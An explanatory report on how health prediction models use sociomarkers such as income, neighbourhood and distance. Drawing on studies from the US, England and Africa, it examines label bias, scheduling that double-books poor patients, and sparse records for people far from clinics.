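# Sociomarkers and health AI: how models that use income, neighbourhood and distance can encode inequity, and how models built in wealthy countries perform in African populations

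## What is a sociomarker, and how does a health model use it?

A health prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates how likely a person is to fall ill, return to hospital or drop out of treatment. Health services use these estimates to choose whom to test, treat or visit. Besides facts about a patient's body, many models now use measurable indicators of the patient's circumstances, such as income, type of insurance, the state of the neighbourhood and the distance to a clinic. These indicators are called sociomarkers. Developers include them because poorer people tend to fall ill sooner. But living in a poor district can raise or lower a patient's priority for help, depending on what the developers chose to predict. A model that is accurate for patients in England or the United States may also estimate risk wrongly in Nigeria or Tanzania, where the same inputs can mean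 something different.

### The parts of a model

QRISK3, an English score for the risk of heart disease and stroke, combines inputs such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and a list of diagnoses with one sociomarker, the Townsend score, which measures the deprivation of the area around the patient's postcode. *Myocardial fibrosis and tissue alterations predict cardiovascular outcomes in chronic kidney disease*, a study that used the same index, says the Townsend score combines local rates of unemployment, overcrowding, car ownership and home ownership.

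The label is the outcome that developers train a model to predict. For QRISK3, Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, used a first record of coronary heart disease, ischaemic stroke or a "mini-stroke" in a patient's general practice, hospital or death records. They estimated a weight for each input from 7.89 million patients, 363,565 of whom developed one of these conditions. Leaving aside some refinements for age, the score then comes from

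risk = 1 − S₀^exp(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

where S₀ is the share of people with reference values on every input who stay free of disease for ten years, each x is one of the patient's inputs, and each w is its weight. A sociomarker is one more term in that sum. Take invented figures: a woman's other inputs give her a 9% risk, and the weight on her postcode raises her rate of disease by a fifth. Her risk becomes 1 − 0.91^1.2, or 10.7%.

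That small step matters because people get a test, a treatment or extra help when their score passes a threshold. The English guideline body NICE recommends that doctors offer a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, to people whose ten-year QRISK3 score is 10% or more. It also tells doctors not to rule out the drug below 10% if the patient wants it or the score may underestimate their risk. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues excluded people with no Townsend score from their study, including homeless people and people who had just moved into new houses.

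### Measuring whether a model works

A handful of measures recur throughout the research on these models. The figures in the examples are invented.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the condition whom the model flags | 100 people fall ill and the model flags 80 of them: 80% |
| Specificity | Share of people without the condition whom the model clears | 900 people stay well and the model clears 810 of them: 90% |
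| Discrimination (C-statistic, or AUC) | How well the model ranks people who have the outcome above those who do not; 0.5 is chance, 1.0 is perfect | Pair each person who fell ill with each who stayed well; the ill person has the higher score in 75 pairs out of 100: 0.75 |
| Calibration | How closely predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs | Of 200 people with a predicted risk of 10%, about 20 fall ill |
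| E/O ratio | Expected cases divided by observed cases | The model predicts 50 cases and 100 occur: 0.5, an underestimate |
| External validation | A test of the finished model on people from a place or time that did not supply its training data | Developers train on 10,000 patients in one city and test on 2,000 in another |

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the ill but also flags more of the healthy. In the table's example, the model flags 170 people, 80 of them correctly, so more than half of those flagged would have stayed well.

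The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a 2024 guideline on reporting prediction models, lists discrimination and calibration separately in its glossary, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. If every score from a model were halved, the C-statistic, which measures discrimination, would stay the same because the patients would still be in the same order. The E/O ratio, which measures calibration, would fall by half. A man whose true ten-year risk is 16% would get a score of 8% and would not be offered a statin.

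The E/O ratio can also hide errors that cancel out between groups. It corresponds to what *Developing clinical prediction models*, a 2024 guide, calls mean calibration, which compares the average predicted risk with the average observed risk. Suppose a model predicts 40 cases in a rich district, where 20 occur, and 60 in a poor one, where 80 occur. The predicted and observed totals are both 100, so the ratio is a perfect 1.0 even though the model underestimates risk in the poor district.

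External validation normally covers both discrimination and calibration, according to *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*. It is a harder test when the new people differ more from those used to develop the model. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues tested QRISK3 on 2.67 million patients from 328 practices they had not used to develop the score, and found C-statistics of 0.88 for women and 0.86 for men. Those practices were all in England and used the same record software as the development practices, so the result is little guide to how the score would perform abroad.

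### The Memphis asthma study

Shin, Mahajan and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "sociomarker" to clinical prediction in *Sociomarkers and biomarkers*. They defined sociomarkers as measurable indicators of the social conditions in which a patient lives, by analogy with biomarkers such as a blood test result. Their aim was only prediction. Ghiara and Russo (2018), in *Reconstructing the mixed mechanisms of health*, proposed "socio-markers" for the more ambitious task of tracing how social conditions lead step by step to disease.

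The data came from 3,678 children who visited one Memphis children's hospital with asthma in 2016. Of these, 823 (22.4%) came back before the end of the year. About 86% had Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. The team linked each child's ZIP code to census figures on poverty and to a city survey of buildings. The seven sociomarkers were insurance type, the poverty rate, the share of empty properties (blight), average housing quality, how unequal that quality was, and the prevalence of dumped trash and of broken windows. The study's "biomarkers" were the number of days the child spent in hospital and a severity grade from the diagnosis code, which are less biological than the name suggests.

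The researchers trained a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, on three sets of inputs. All three sets included age, sex and race.

| Inputs besides age, sex and race | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomarkers and sociomarkers | 66.05% | 64.82% | 67.63% |
| Biomarkers only | 65.39% | 64.07% | 67.11% |
| Sociomarkers only | 61.17% | 60.11% | 62.59% |

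The model's accuracy should be compared with 50%, the score expected from guessing, because Shin and colleagues trained and tested it on equal numbers of children who did and did not return. They matched the 823 children who returned with 823 drawn at random from those who did not, and repeated the whole process 1,000 times with fresh draws. In the original, unbalanced group, a rule that predicted "no return" for every child would be right 77.6% of the time, which makes the model's accuracy look poor. But that rule would find none of the children who needed help.

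Only 22% of the 3,678 children returned, so a hospital would see a smaller share of returning children than in an even mix. If the full model's sensitivity and specificity held for all 3,678, it would flag about 1,460 children, of whom about 530 would return. That is 37% of those flagged, which could be a useful gain for a hospital with a few nurses to send out. Without the sociomarkers, the model would miss about six more of the returning children and raise about fifteen more false alarms, so in this study the sociomarkers added very little to age and the hospital record. The team reported the difference as statistically significant, but their test compared 1,000 reruns on the same children, and enough reruns will make almost any gap significant. With a support vector machine, the gain was larger, at 2.5 percentage points, though every version of that model did worse than its random forest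 counterpart.

According to the paper's abstract, the sociomarker model correctly predicted two out of three patients at risk, but its sensitivity was 60%, or about three in five. The 61% can't be credited to the sociomarkers alone, because the model also used age, sex and race. Age was by far its most important input, with 44% of the total importance. The team didn't run a model on age, sex and race alone, so we can't tell from this study how much of the difference between 50% and 61% came from the neighbourhood data.

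Every child in a ZIP code has the same neighbourhood values, so a model could memorise the 29 ZIP codes and learn nothing about poverty. To check, the researchers trained the sociomarker model on 23 ZIP codes and tested it on the other six, again 1,000 times. Accuracy was 66.60% on the unseen ZIP codes and only 56.66% in training, the reverse of what would be expected. Shin and colleagues suggest that uneven numbers of children and of returns across ZIP codes may explain this, and call for a larger dataset. They also do not make clear whether the six test ZIP codes had an even mix of classes. If they did not, 50% is the wrong baseline. The result is weak evidence that the model works in other neighbourhoods, and no evidence about other cities, because every child came from the same hospital.

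The label also does not count return visits to other hospitals. Because the records stop on 31 December, a child first seen in December had a few weeks to return, while one first seen in January had almost a year.

### Kinds of sociomarker

Some sociomarkers describe the individual, usually insurance type, education or occupation, and clinics often record these already. Others are area-level measures, such as the poverty rate in Memphis or the Townsend score in England, which researchers compute for a district or postcode and assign to everyone who lives there. Area-level measures cost little because the census already collects the data, and this is a large part of their appeal. But a well-paid person in a poor district counts as poor. Kimenai and Shah (2024), in *Use of social deprivation status in primary prevention cardiovascular risk scores*, expect substantial mismatch between individual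 and area-level measures. They also note that districts grow richer or poorer, so the scores need regular updates.

Whether area-level or individual-level measures predict better is unsettled. In *Validating 8 Area-Based Measures of Social Risk for Predicting Health and Mortality*, Limburg, Rehkopf and colleagues (2025) compared measures in more than 2.8 million American patients. The Area Deprivation Index, an area-level measure, was the most consistent predictor across subgroups, ahead of the individual-level measures. Cromer, Hysong and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Considerations for using Social Determinants of Health for Disease Prediction*, used detailed survey answers from individuals. They found that income and education accounted for most of the predictive signal at the individual level, and that many of their risk scores improved when they included both levels.

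Housing-based measures infer a family's circumstances from its home. In Zanzibar, *Machine learning for maternal health* (Fredriksson, Fulcher and colleagues, 2022) used the material of the roof and floor, the source of drinking water and whether the house had electricity. The American HOUSES index is also housing-based. The building survey in Memphis is both housing-based and area-level, because the team averaged it over whole ZIP codes. Geographic sociomarkers record where a person lives in relation to care. Fredriksson and colleagues had no direct measure of distance, so they used the price of a taxi to the delivery facility as a proxy, or stand-in. Proxies for poverty and distance may not mean the same thing in different settings.

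### How much sociomarkers add

The small gain in Memphis is fairly typical of models that already use a good medical record. Bhavsar, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Value of Neighborhood Socioeconomic Status in Predicting Risk of Outcomes*, trained models on about 90,000 patients in Durham, North Carolina, and tested them on about 123,000. Adding a neighbourhood index to the record raised the C-statistic for asthma admissions from 0.752 to 0.756. The index alone reached 0.608 for asthma admissions and 0.500 for stroke, which is no better than chance, even though people in poorer neighbourhoods had strokes measurably sooner. In a group that large, a difference can be real and still be of almost no use to a doctor trying to predict which patient will be next. Schuler, O'Súilleabháin and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Value of Neighborhood Socioeconomic Status in Models*, similarly found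 that 27 neighbourhood variables did not improve one-year predictions of cost, hospital use or death among 2.95 million patients of the Californian health system Kaiser Permanente.

One reason is that the record already contains much of the information. Bhavsar and colleagues explained 29% of the variation in the neighbourhood index using only age, sex, race and insurance. However, in *Leveraging a machine learning model to predict hospital readmission risk*, a 2026 study, area-level social data markedly improved predictions of readmission within 30 days, to an AUC of 0.79, and accounted for 36% of the model's explanatory structure. Such shares are a poor guide to how much worse a model would perform without those inputs. In the full Memphis model, the seven sociomarkers together accounted for about 30% of the importance but improved accuracy by less than one point.

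All these comparisons measure ranking or accuracy across the whole population. A model can do well on them and still be poorly calibrated in the poorest groups. Kimenai and Shah report a comparison of three heart-risk scores in Scotland, of which only the Scottish score, ASSIGN, includes deprivation. The European and American scores persistently underestimated risk in the most deprived areas, while ASSIGN performed well at every level of deprivation. Including a sociomarker can change whether people in a poor district reach the threshold for treatment, even if it barely changes the C-statistic.

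### What health services do with the scores

The usual purpose of these models is to ration scarce resources. Schuler and colleagues reason that if an intervention works equally well for everyone, giving it to the people at highest risk prevents the most harm for the money. Their reasoning depends on that condition, because a high score does not itself show that a patient would benefit more than others from the intervention.

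Fredriksson and colleagues built their model to help community health workers in Zanzibar identify women likely to give birth at home and offer them extra visits. They trained it on 14,572 women, half of whom had given birth at home, and tested it on a separate group in which about 23% had. Their chosen model correctly identified 74.4% of home births and 71.8% of facility births. Its overall accuracy was 72.4%, lower than the 77% they would have got by predicting a facility birth for everyone. The model is still more useful, because that prediction would lead to no extra visits. Out of every 100 women, the model would flag about 17 of the 23 who go on to deliver at home, along with 22 who do not. The team planned to use the approach in the national programme but did not report results from practice.

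*Predicting Treatment Interruption Among People Living With HIV in Nigeria* (Ogbechie, Fischer Walker and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that used age, occupation, education, local government area and clinical data to predict which patients starting HIV drugs would fail to collect a refill within 28 days of their appointment. On test data the model had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 88%. The researchers programmed it into the national record system, and case managers were to give additional monitoring and psychosocial support to patients who scored above 50%. Over 15 weeks at the pilot sites, the model scored 25 new patients. Most new patients were by then getting a 90-day supply of drugs, which put them outside the model's scope. The scores ran from 1.8% to 25.7%, so nobody was flagged or received the extra help. Interruptions had fallen from 58.6% of patients before 2017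 to 14.2% by 2019–2021, before the pilot began, so the model did not cause that fall.

American health systems also use social need as the label instead of an input, predicting from medical records who is short of food, money or stable housing. Razzano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, reviewed 17 American studies that used AI to identify social risks among low-income patients. Few had external validation, and only one evaluated a structured intervention, a programme that offered financial assistance to cancer outpatients at risk of hardship.

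## How can a model that predicts well send help to the wrong patients?

A health service can send help to the wrong patients even when its model predicts accurately. Sometimes the developers have chosen a label that doesn't measure need, so the model accurately predicts something else. Sometimes the label is reasonable, but the service uses the predictions in a way that helps people who are already doing well. The C-statistic and the E/O ratio don't detect either fault, because both only compare predictions with the label.

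### Spending as a stand-in for illness

The best-known case of a wrong label is an American algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex health problems extra primary care appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million Americans a year. Outsiders can rarely examine these tools, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had this algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

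The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs, to predict a patient's total medical spending the following year. Race was not an input. At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolment. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, all insured.

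Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar health costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were more ill than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had higher blood pressure and blood sugar. The researchers calculated from earlier research that the gap in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

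The two results fit together because the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose the algorithm correctly predicts that, of two patients with the same number of conditions, the white patient will cost $9,000 and the Black patient $7,200. If the threshold for getting a nurse is $8,000, only the white patient gets one. Using the score to measure need therefore treats lower spending as a sign of better health.

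Obermeyer and colleagues give two explanations for the lower spending. Even with insurance, poorer patients find it harder to use care because of distance, transport, work or child care. Race can also affect spending directly, through patients' distrust of the health system or doctors' perceptions of Black patients. The study did not measure how much each contributed. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that many got care late.

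To estimate how much the label mattered, the team simulated a fairer selection. They swapped a white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients flagged automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These are shares of the patients flagged, though the paper's abstract reads as if they were shares of Black patients. Across the whole sample, this works out to about 4.5% of Black patients' records flagged by the algorithm, and about 12% after the swaps.

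Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample, so they were already over-represented among those flagged. A hospital that checked only whether each group got its proportionate share of places would have found nothing wrong.

Doctors made most of the enrolment decisions but corrected little of this. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions within each score band would have given 26.9%.

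### What changes when the label changes

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict: total spending, avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the year. The table describes the 3% of patients who scored highest on each model.

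| Label | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The researchers describe the models' predictive performance as notably similar, which is true for avoidable spending. But the patients flagged by the chronic-conditions model accounted for about 40% more of the population's illness than those flagged by the spending model, and about a quarter less of its spending. The best label depends on the programme's purpose. An insurer that wants to find its most expensive members is right to use spending. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management does not reduce costs overall. It mainly prevents crises, and the avoidable-spending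 and chronic-conditions labels are closer to that purpose.

None of the retrained models came near 46.5%. The swaps used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance, so that figure measures the size of the bias and isn't a target a hospital could expect to reach. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label, since undiagnosed conditions are not in the record.

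The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The maker and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and the excess fell 84% to 7,758. In 2019 the researchers were working with the company, unpaid, to build a better label into a future version.

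The label also determines how a model uses a sociomarker. Suppose people who live far from a clinic spend less because they miss appointments. A model trained to predict spending will give distance a negative weight, and will rank a distant patient below an equally ill one who lives nearby. If the model were instead trained to predict accurately recorded illness, distance would get a weight near zero, or a positive one if remote patients tend to be sicker. The 2024 paper *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* re-examines the care-management case to study how a biased label interacts with the choice of inputs.

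### Cost-trained tools since 2019

Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that eight of the top American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment. The Society had earlier evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost. Insurers still depend on such tools. One insurer told researchers in a 2023 study, *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, that it used algorithms in almost every part of its business, including care management.

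Some developers have since tested or redesigned their models. Milliman, a firm that sells cost-based risk scores, tested its Medicare models for racial bias on a 5% sample of people in the traditional government programme. UC Davis Health's *New algorithm can help identify patients in need of care management* describes a model designed to find patients before their problems lead to an emergency visit or a hospital stay. That aim is close to predicting avoidable spending, and the Black share of flagged patients was 1.5 times as large with that label as with total spending.

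*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested AEquity, a tool for detecting bias, on the care-management problem. Using a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, the tool could identify which of the three labels would produce the least bias. A hospital could run a check of that size before training a full model.

*Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost*, a 2024 study of Medicaid patients, checked its cost predictions for racial bias by comparing them with observed costs in each racial group. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have passed that test, because it predicted costs accurately for both Black and white patients. To find the bias, a hospital has to compare the health of Black and white patients who have the same risk score.

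Medicare's payments to health plans raise the same problem on a larger scale, because the formulas behind them predict spending. If a group has received too little care, an accurate formula will keep allotting too little money for it. *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), proposes "fair spending targets" for racial and ethnic groups and tests two algorithms built to meet them. The researchers conclude that payments could become fairer without a loss of overall predictive performance. These scattered examples do not show how many health systems still choose patients with a score trained on cost.

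### The Chicago length-of-stay model

At the University of Chicago's hospital, the label was sound, but the plan for using it was flawed. *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018) presents the case as hypothetical, then says in its conclusion that it comes from a real project. Marshall Chin, a physician and co-author, gave more detail in a UChicago Medicine interview, *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal*. The work began at the end of 2017, according to Nordling's *A fairer way forward for AI in health care*.

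The hospital wanted patients to go home as soon as they were ready. Its data team planned to predict which patients were likely to leave early and assign each a case manager, who would deal with anything that might delay discharge. The team first built the model from clinical data, then added patients' ZIP codes, which made the predictions more accurate.

Patients from poor or mainly African American neighbourhoods tended to stay longer, so the model that used ZIP codes rated them less likely to be discharged early. The case managers would therefore have gone mostly to white, better-educated and richer patients, who were already the most likely to leave early. Chin says the data team were "horrified" by this. They took the problem to the hospital's Diversity and Equity Committee, and together they drew up a checklist for building and using models. The team caught the problem before the hospital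 had assigned case managers in this way. Neither account gives figures for the gain in accuracy or for the number of patients who would have been affected.

An invented example shows how much depended on the plan for using the predictions. Suppose a hospital has 100 inpatients, half of them from poor districts, and enough case managers for 20. Patients from poor districts make up 5 of the 20 with the shortest predicted stays and 15 of the 20 with the longest. With the same predictions, the hospital gives poor patients a quarter of the places if it helps those with the shortest predicted stays, and three-quarters if it helps those with the longest.

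Reversing the list would not necessarily be right either, since a long predicted stay does not show that a case manager would shorten it. A case manager might get a woman home two days sooner if she is staying nine days because nobody has arranged care at home, but might not help a man who is staying nine days because of a severe infection. If the only aim is to free beds, it could make sense to start with patients who are nearly ready to leave. To find out which patients case managers help most, the hospital would have to assign them at random to some patients at each level of predicted stay and measure the days saved.

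Rajkomar and colleagues propose a more direct remedy called equal allocation. The hospital adjusts the threshold for each group until the groups receive help in proportion to their numbers, allowing for differences in illness if necessary. That allowance is essential because, in the care-management case, Black patients received more places than their numbers alone would have given them, but still fewer than their illness warranted.

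### Missed appointments and double-booking

Some clinics use predictions to give certain patients worse service. Clinics lose money and time when patients miss appointments, so many book two patients into one slot, hoping one will not come. Newer scheduling systems predict each patient's chance of attending and double-book those with the lowest. In the United States, low-income patients miss more appointments, and Black patients are more likely to have low incomes, so the double-booked slots go disproportionately to Black patients.

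Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues (2022), in *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI*, explain the effect with five patients and four half-hour slots. Patients A and B, who are not Black, are likely to come, while C, D and E, who are Black, are less likely to. A gets the first slot, D and E share the second, C gets the third and B gets the last.

Suppose that C, D and E each have a 60% chance of attending. D and E will both turn up 36% of the time, and one of them will then wait half an hour. So will C, if C comes. These are the average waits for a patient who does attend:

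| Patient | Average wait |
|---|---|
| A | 0 minutes |
| B | 6.5 minutes |
| C | 10.8 minutes |
| D and E | 9 minutes each |

The three Black patients wait 9.6 minutes on average, and the other two wait 3.2. The result would be the same even if the predictions were exactly right. The burden of the system falls on patients who had a high predicted risk of missing the appointment but came anyway.

Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) used data from a large specialty clinic in *Overbooked and Overlooked* and found that Black patients would wait about 30% longer than other patients under a state-of-the-art scheduling system. Healthcare IT News reported that the dataset covered about 40,000 appointments from the East Coast. The publisher's press release, INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), presents this as a finding about doctors' offices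 in general, but the result comes from experiments with one clinic's data.

The researchers tried several remedies. Their proposed fix keeps the predictions and changes what the scheduler minimises. The usual scheduler minimises a weighted total of all patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime. In the "race-aware" version, the waiting time that counts is that of whichever racial group would wait longest. Shanklin and colleagues compare it with three alternatives:

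| Method | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Usual predictive double-booking | about 30% | none |
| Same predicted attendance for everyone | none | 14% |
| No socio-economic inputs, such as ZIP code | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | not statistically significant | 1% |

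The race-aware schedule performed best of these options, removing nearly all of the gap at almost no cost to the clinic. But it requires the clinic to use each patient's race in scheduling, and Shanklin and colleagues accept that some clinics will be reluctant to do this and that the law varies between uses and countries. Leaving out the socio-economic inputs left a larger gap and cost the clinic more, partly because a patient's record of missed appointments still correlates with race. INFORMS notes that clinics could apply the same method to groups defined by socio-economic status. The published experiments compared racial groups, so they do not show how much longer poor patients of any race would wait.

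### When the same score triggers a phone call

A clinic can also treat a high risk of absence as a sign that the patient needs help to attend. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland that serves many low-income patients, did this in a randomised trial. *Reducing Disparities in No Show Rates Using Predictive Model-Driven Live Appointment Reminders* (Tarabichi, Higginbotham and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial, which tested whether phone calls would add anything to automated reminders. According to Case Western Reserve University (2023), which ran the study with MetroHealth, the team selected adult patients whose predicted chance of missing their appointment was at least 15%. Between January and September 2022, staff phoned a random selection of these patients and offered transport or a remote appointment to those who described an obstacle to attending.

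Black patients who received calls missed 36% fewer appointments than those who did not. If 25% would otherwise have missed their visit, a 36% reduction would bring that to 16%. The calls are the likely cause, because the team chose at random whom to phone. The trial is weaker evidence for the model's value, since everyone in the comparison already had a high score. It can't show whether calling high scorers works better than calling the same number of patients picked without a score.

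A patient without a car gets a lift if the clinic responds to a high no-show score with a phone call, but waits longer if the clinic double-books the appointment. The longer wait may make the next visit less likely and push the score up again.

The effect of an error in the score reverses in the same way. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* (Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues, 2025) tested the first version of a model that predicts which patients will miss appointments. The model comes from Epic, a large American medical records software company, and more than 142 health care organisations use it. Among 92,457 patients at 12 community clinics in Texas, its AUC was 0.58, only a little better than chance. The ratio of expected to observed missed appointments (E/O) was 0.99 overall, close to the ideal of 1, but 0.86 for Black patients, so the model underestimated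 how often they would miss appointments.

That error would deprive some Black patients of a call they needed if a clinic phones patients with high scores, but it would spare some Black patients a crowded slot if the clinic double-books high-scoring patients instead. Agovi and colleagues considered only phone calls and similar outreach. They found that the model was modestly more useful than contacting everyone or no one if the clinic set its threshold between 20% and 30%, and warned that some racial and ethnic groups could miss out on help, depending on the threshold.

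## What does a model learn about people who rarely reach a clinic?

Changing a model's label from spending to diagnoses helps only if illnesses are recorded. For that to happen, a sick person must reach a clinic, a health worker must recognise the disease, and someone must write it down where the model's developers can find it. For people who live far from care or can't afford it, one of these steps often fails. Some never get a diagnosis. Others have a history scattered across several clinics, or a file with few measurements for a model to use.

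### Two villages with the same amount of illness

In a hypothetical example, two villages each have 1,000 people, 10% of whom are ill. In the village near the clinic, 80% of the sick reach it, compared with 30% in the far village. Developers train a model on the clinic's records, with distance to the clinic as an input.

| | Near village | Far village |
|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 100 | 100 |
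| Cases in the clinic's records | 80 | 30 |
| Risk the model predicts | 8% | 3% |
| Expected cases ÷ recorded cases | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Expected cases ÷ true cases | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Ill people without a diagnosis | 20 | 70 |

The model's predictions match the clinic's records perfectly but are wrong about need. A health service that ranks villages by predicted risk will send its outreach team to the near village, where 20 people are undiagnosed, instead of the far one, where 70 are. Checking the predictions against the clinic's records won't expose the mistake, because those 70 people are missing from the records too.

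The model has in effect estimated a product:

recorded rate = true rate × share of the sick who get a diagnosis

The two factors cannot be separated using the records alone, so an audit needs outside information, such as a household survey. The model would rank the far village first only if more than 26.7% of the people there were ill (0.3 × 26.7% = 8%).

Outreach can then widen the gap. Suppose the team finds all 20 undiagnosed people in the near village. If the same number fall ill next year and the team returns, the records will show 100 cases from the near village and 30 from the far one. A retrained model will predict 10% and 3%, although the number of ill people in each village has not changed.

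Assuming that people who rarely reach a clinic fall ill as often as everyone else probably understates their illness. *The winding road to health*, a review of research on infectious disease in low- and middle-income countries, reports that most studies linked poor access to care with more disease and higher mortality. In one Kenyan study, malaria incidence rose 2.5-fold as the journey to the nearest health facility lengthened from ten minutes to two hours.

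### Hospital records in Tanzania and Ethiopia

Manongi, Mtei and colleagues (2014), in *Inpatient child mortality by travel time to hospital in a rural area*, measured how much sparser a hospital's records become with distance. They studied 3,111 children under five admitted with fever to a district hospital in north-east Tanzania during a year in 2005–06, and estimated the travel time from each village.

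| Travel time | Admissions per 1,000 children a year | Hospital deaths per 1,000 children a year | Deaths per 100 children admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 hours | 138 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 2–2.9 hours | 117 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 3–3.9 hours | 26 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| 4–4.9 hours | 38 | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| 5–5.9 hours | 27 | 2.4 | 8.9 |
| 6 hours or more | 9.7 | 1.2 | 12.2 |

A developer could train three models on this register and get contradictory results. A model of admissions would give a child living six hours away about a fourteenth of the risk of a child living nearby. A model of hospital deaths across the whole population would give the distant child about a quarter of the risk, but a model of deaths among admitted children would give that child four times the risk, because distant families came later and with sicker children.

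Some of the extra admissions from nearby villages were mild cases, to which Manongi and colleagues attribute much of the difference in death rates among admitted children. Treating the fall in admissions with distance as a direct measure of the serious illness missing from the register would therefore overstate it. They also found signs of serious unmet need, especially among girls. Among admitted children from villages three or more hours away, 10.5% of the girls died in hospital, compared with 6.1% of the boys, yet families had brought only 342 girls and 462 boys. The researchers suspect that families favoured boys when the journey was costly. A model trained on these admissions would rate girls from distant villages as least in need of a hospital.

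Poletti, Parlamento and colleagues (2018), in *The hidden burden of measles in Ethiopia*, estimated how many measles cases never reached the hospital in the town of Woliso. Between 2013 and 2017, the hospital admitted 71 measles patients per 10,000 townspeople, but only about 15 per 10,000 from a district 30 km away. The team fitted a model of measles transmission to the admissions, assuming that people caught measles at the same rate throughout the area, and estimated that the share of infected people who reached the hospital fell from 31% in the town to 5.7% at 30 km. The hospital saw 1,512 of an estimated 3,821 severe cases, or 40%.

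That estimate ranges from 1,969 to 5,671 severe cases, so the hospital may have recorded anywhere from 27% to 77% of them. If measles was rarer in the countryside, the hospital missed fewer cases. Poletti and colleagues support their assumption by showing that the epidemics rose and fell together across districts, and that admissions for other illnesses also declined with distance. Their estimate of 2,337 deaths, of which the hospital recorded 28, is less certain. They assume that every severe case the hospital missed was fatal, though the total would still exceed 1,100 if only half were.

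### Histories split between clinics

A patient who moves can drop out of one clinic's records while still getting treatment elsewhere. Fox, Bor and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating retention in HIV care accounting for patient transfers*, measured how often this happens in South Africa. The country's public laboratories store every HIV monitoring test but had no shared patient number, so the team matched tests by name, birth date, sex and place. They followed 55,836 people who began treatment between 2004 and 2006. Six years later, 29.1% were still having tests at the clinic where they started, but 63.3% were having them at any public clinic. Nearly half of the patients who were no longer tested at their first clinic were in care somewhere else.

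The matching missed roughly 9% of true links, and 9.5% of the links it made were wrong. Looser matching rules barely changed the result.

Murphy, Shumba and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of facility-level antiretroviral treatment patient status utilizing a national-level laboratory cohort*, studied one large Johannesburg HIV clinic. Of its 20,093 patients, 73% had a test at another facility at some point. In 2017, 13,981 of the patients were in care somewhere, but 3,500 of these (25%) had no visit on record at the clinic. Patients whose status was wrong in the records had typically been on treatment for 2.2 years, compared with 5.6 years for the rest, and were somewhat younger and more often women.

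A model trained on this clinic's visits to predict who will abandon treatment would tend to exaggerate the risk for newer patients, partly because they change clinics. This is the opposite of the error in the two villages, and it would lead case managers to pursue people who are already getting their drugs.

Researchers have built several models to predict this outcome, known as loss to follow-up. *Enhanced language models for predicting and understanding HIV care disengagement* cites earlier models with AUCs of 0.68 in South Africa and 0.65 in Tanzania, and presents a language model trained on Tanzanian clinic records that did better. A higher AUC is hard to interpret when the label is faulty, and some patients labelled as drop-outs may have moved. *Applying Machine Learning to Predict Loss to Follow-Up*, which describes models for Haiti, acknowledges that unannounced transfers may have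 distorted the label. It also warns that the models may work better for "data-rich" patients, who attend regularly and so have fuller files.

### Thin records and missed cases

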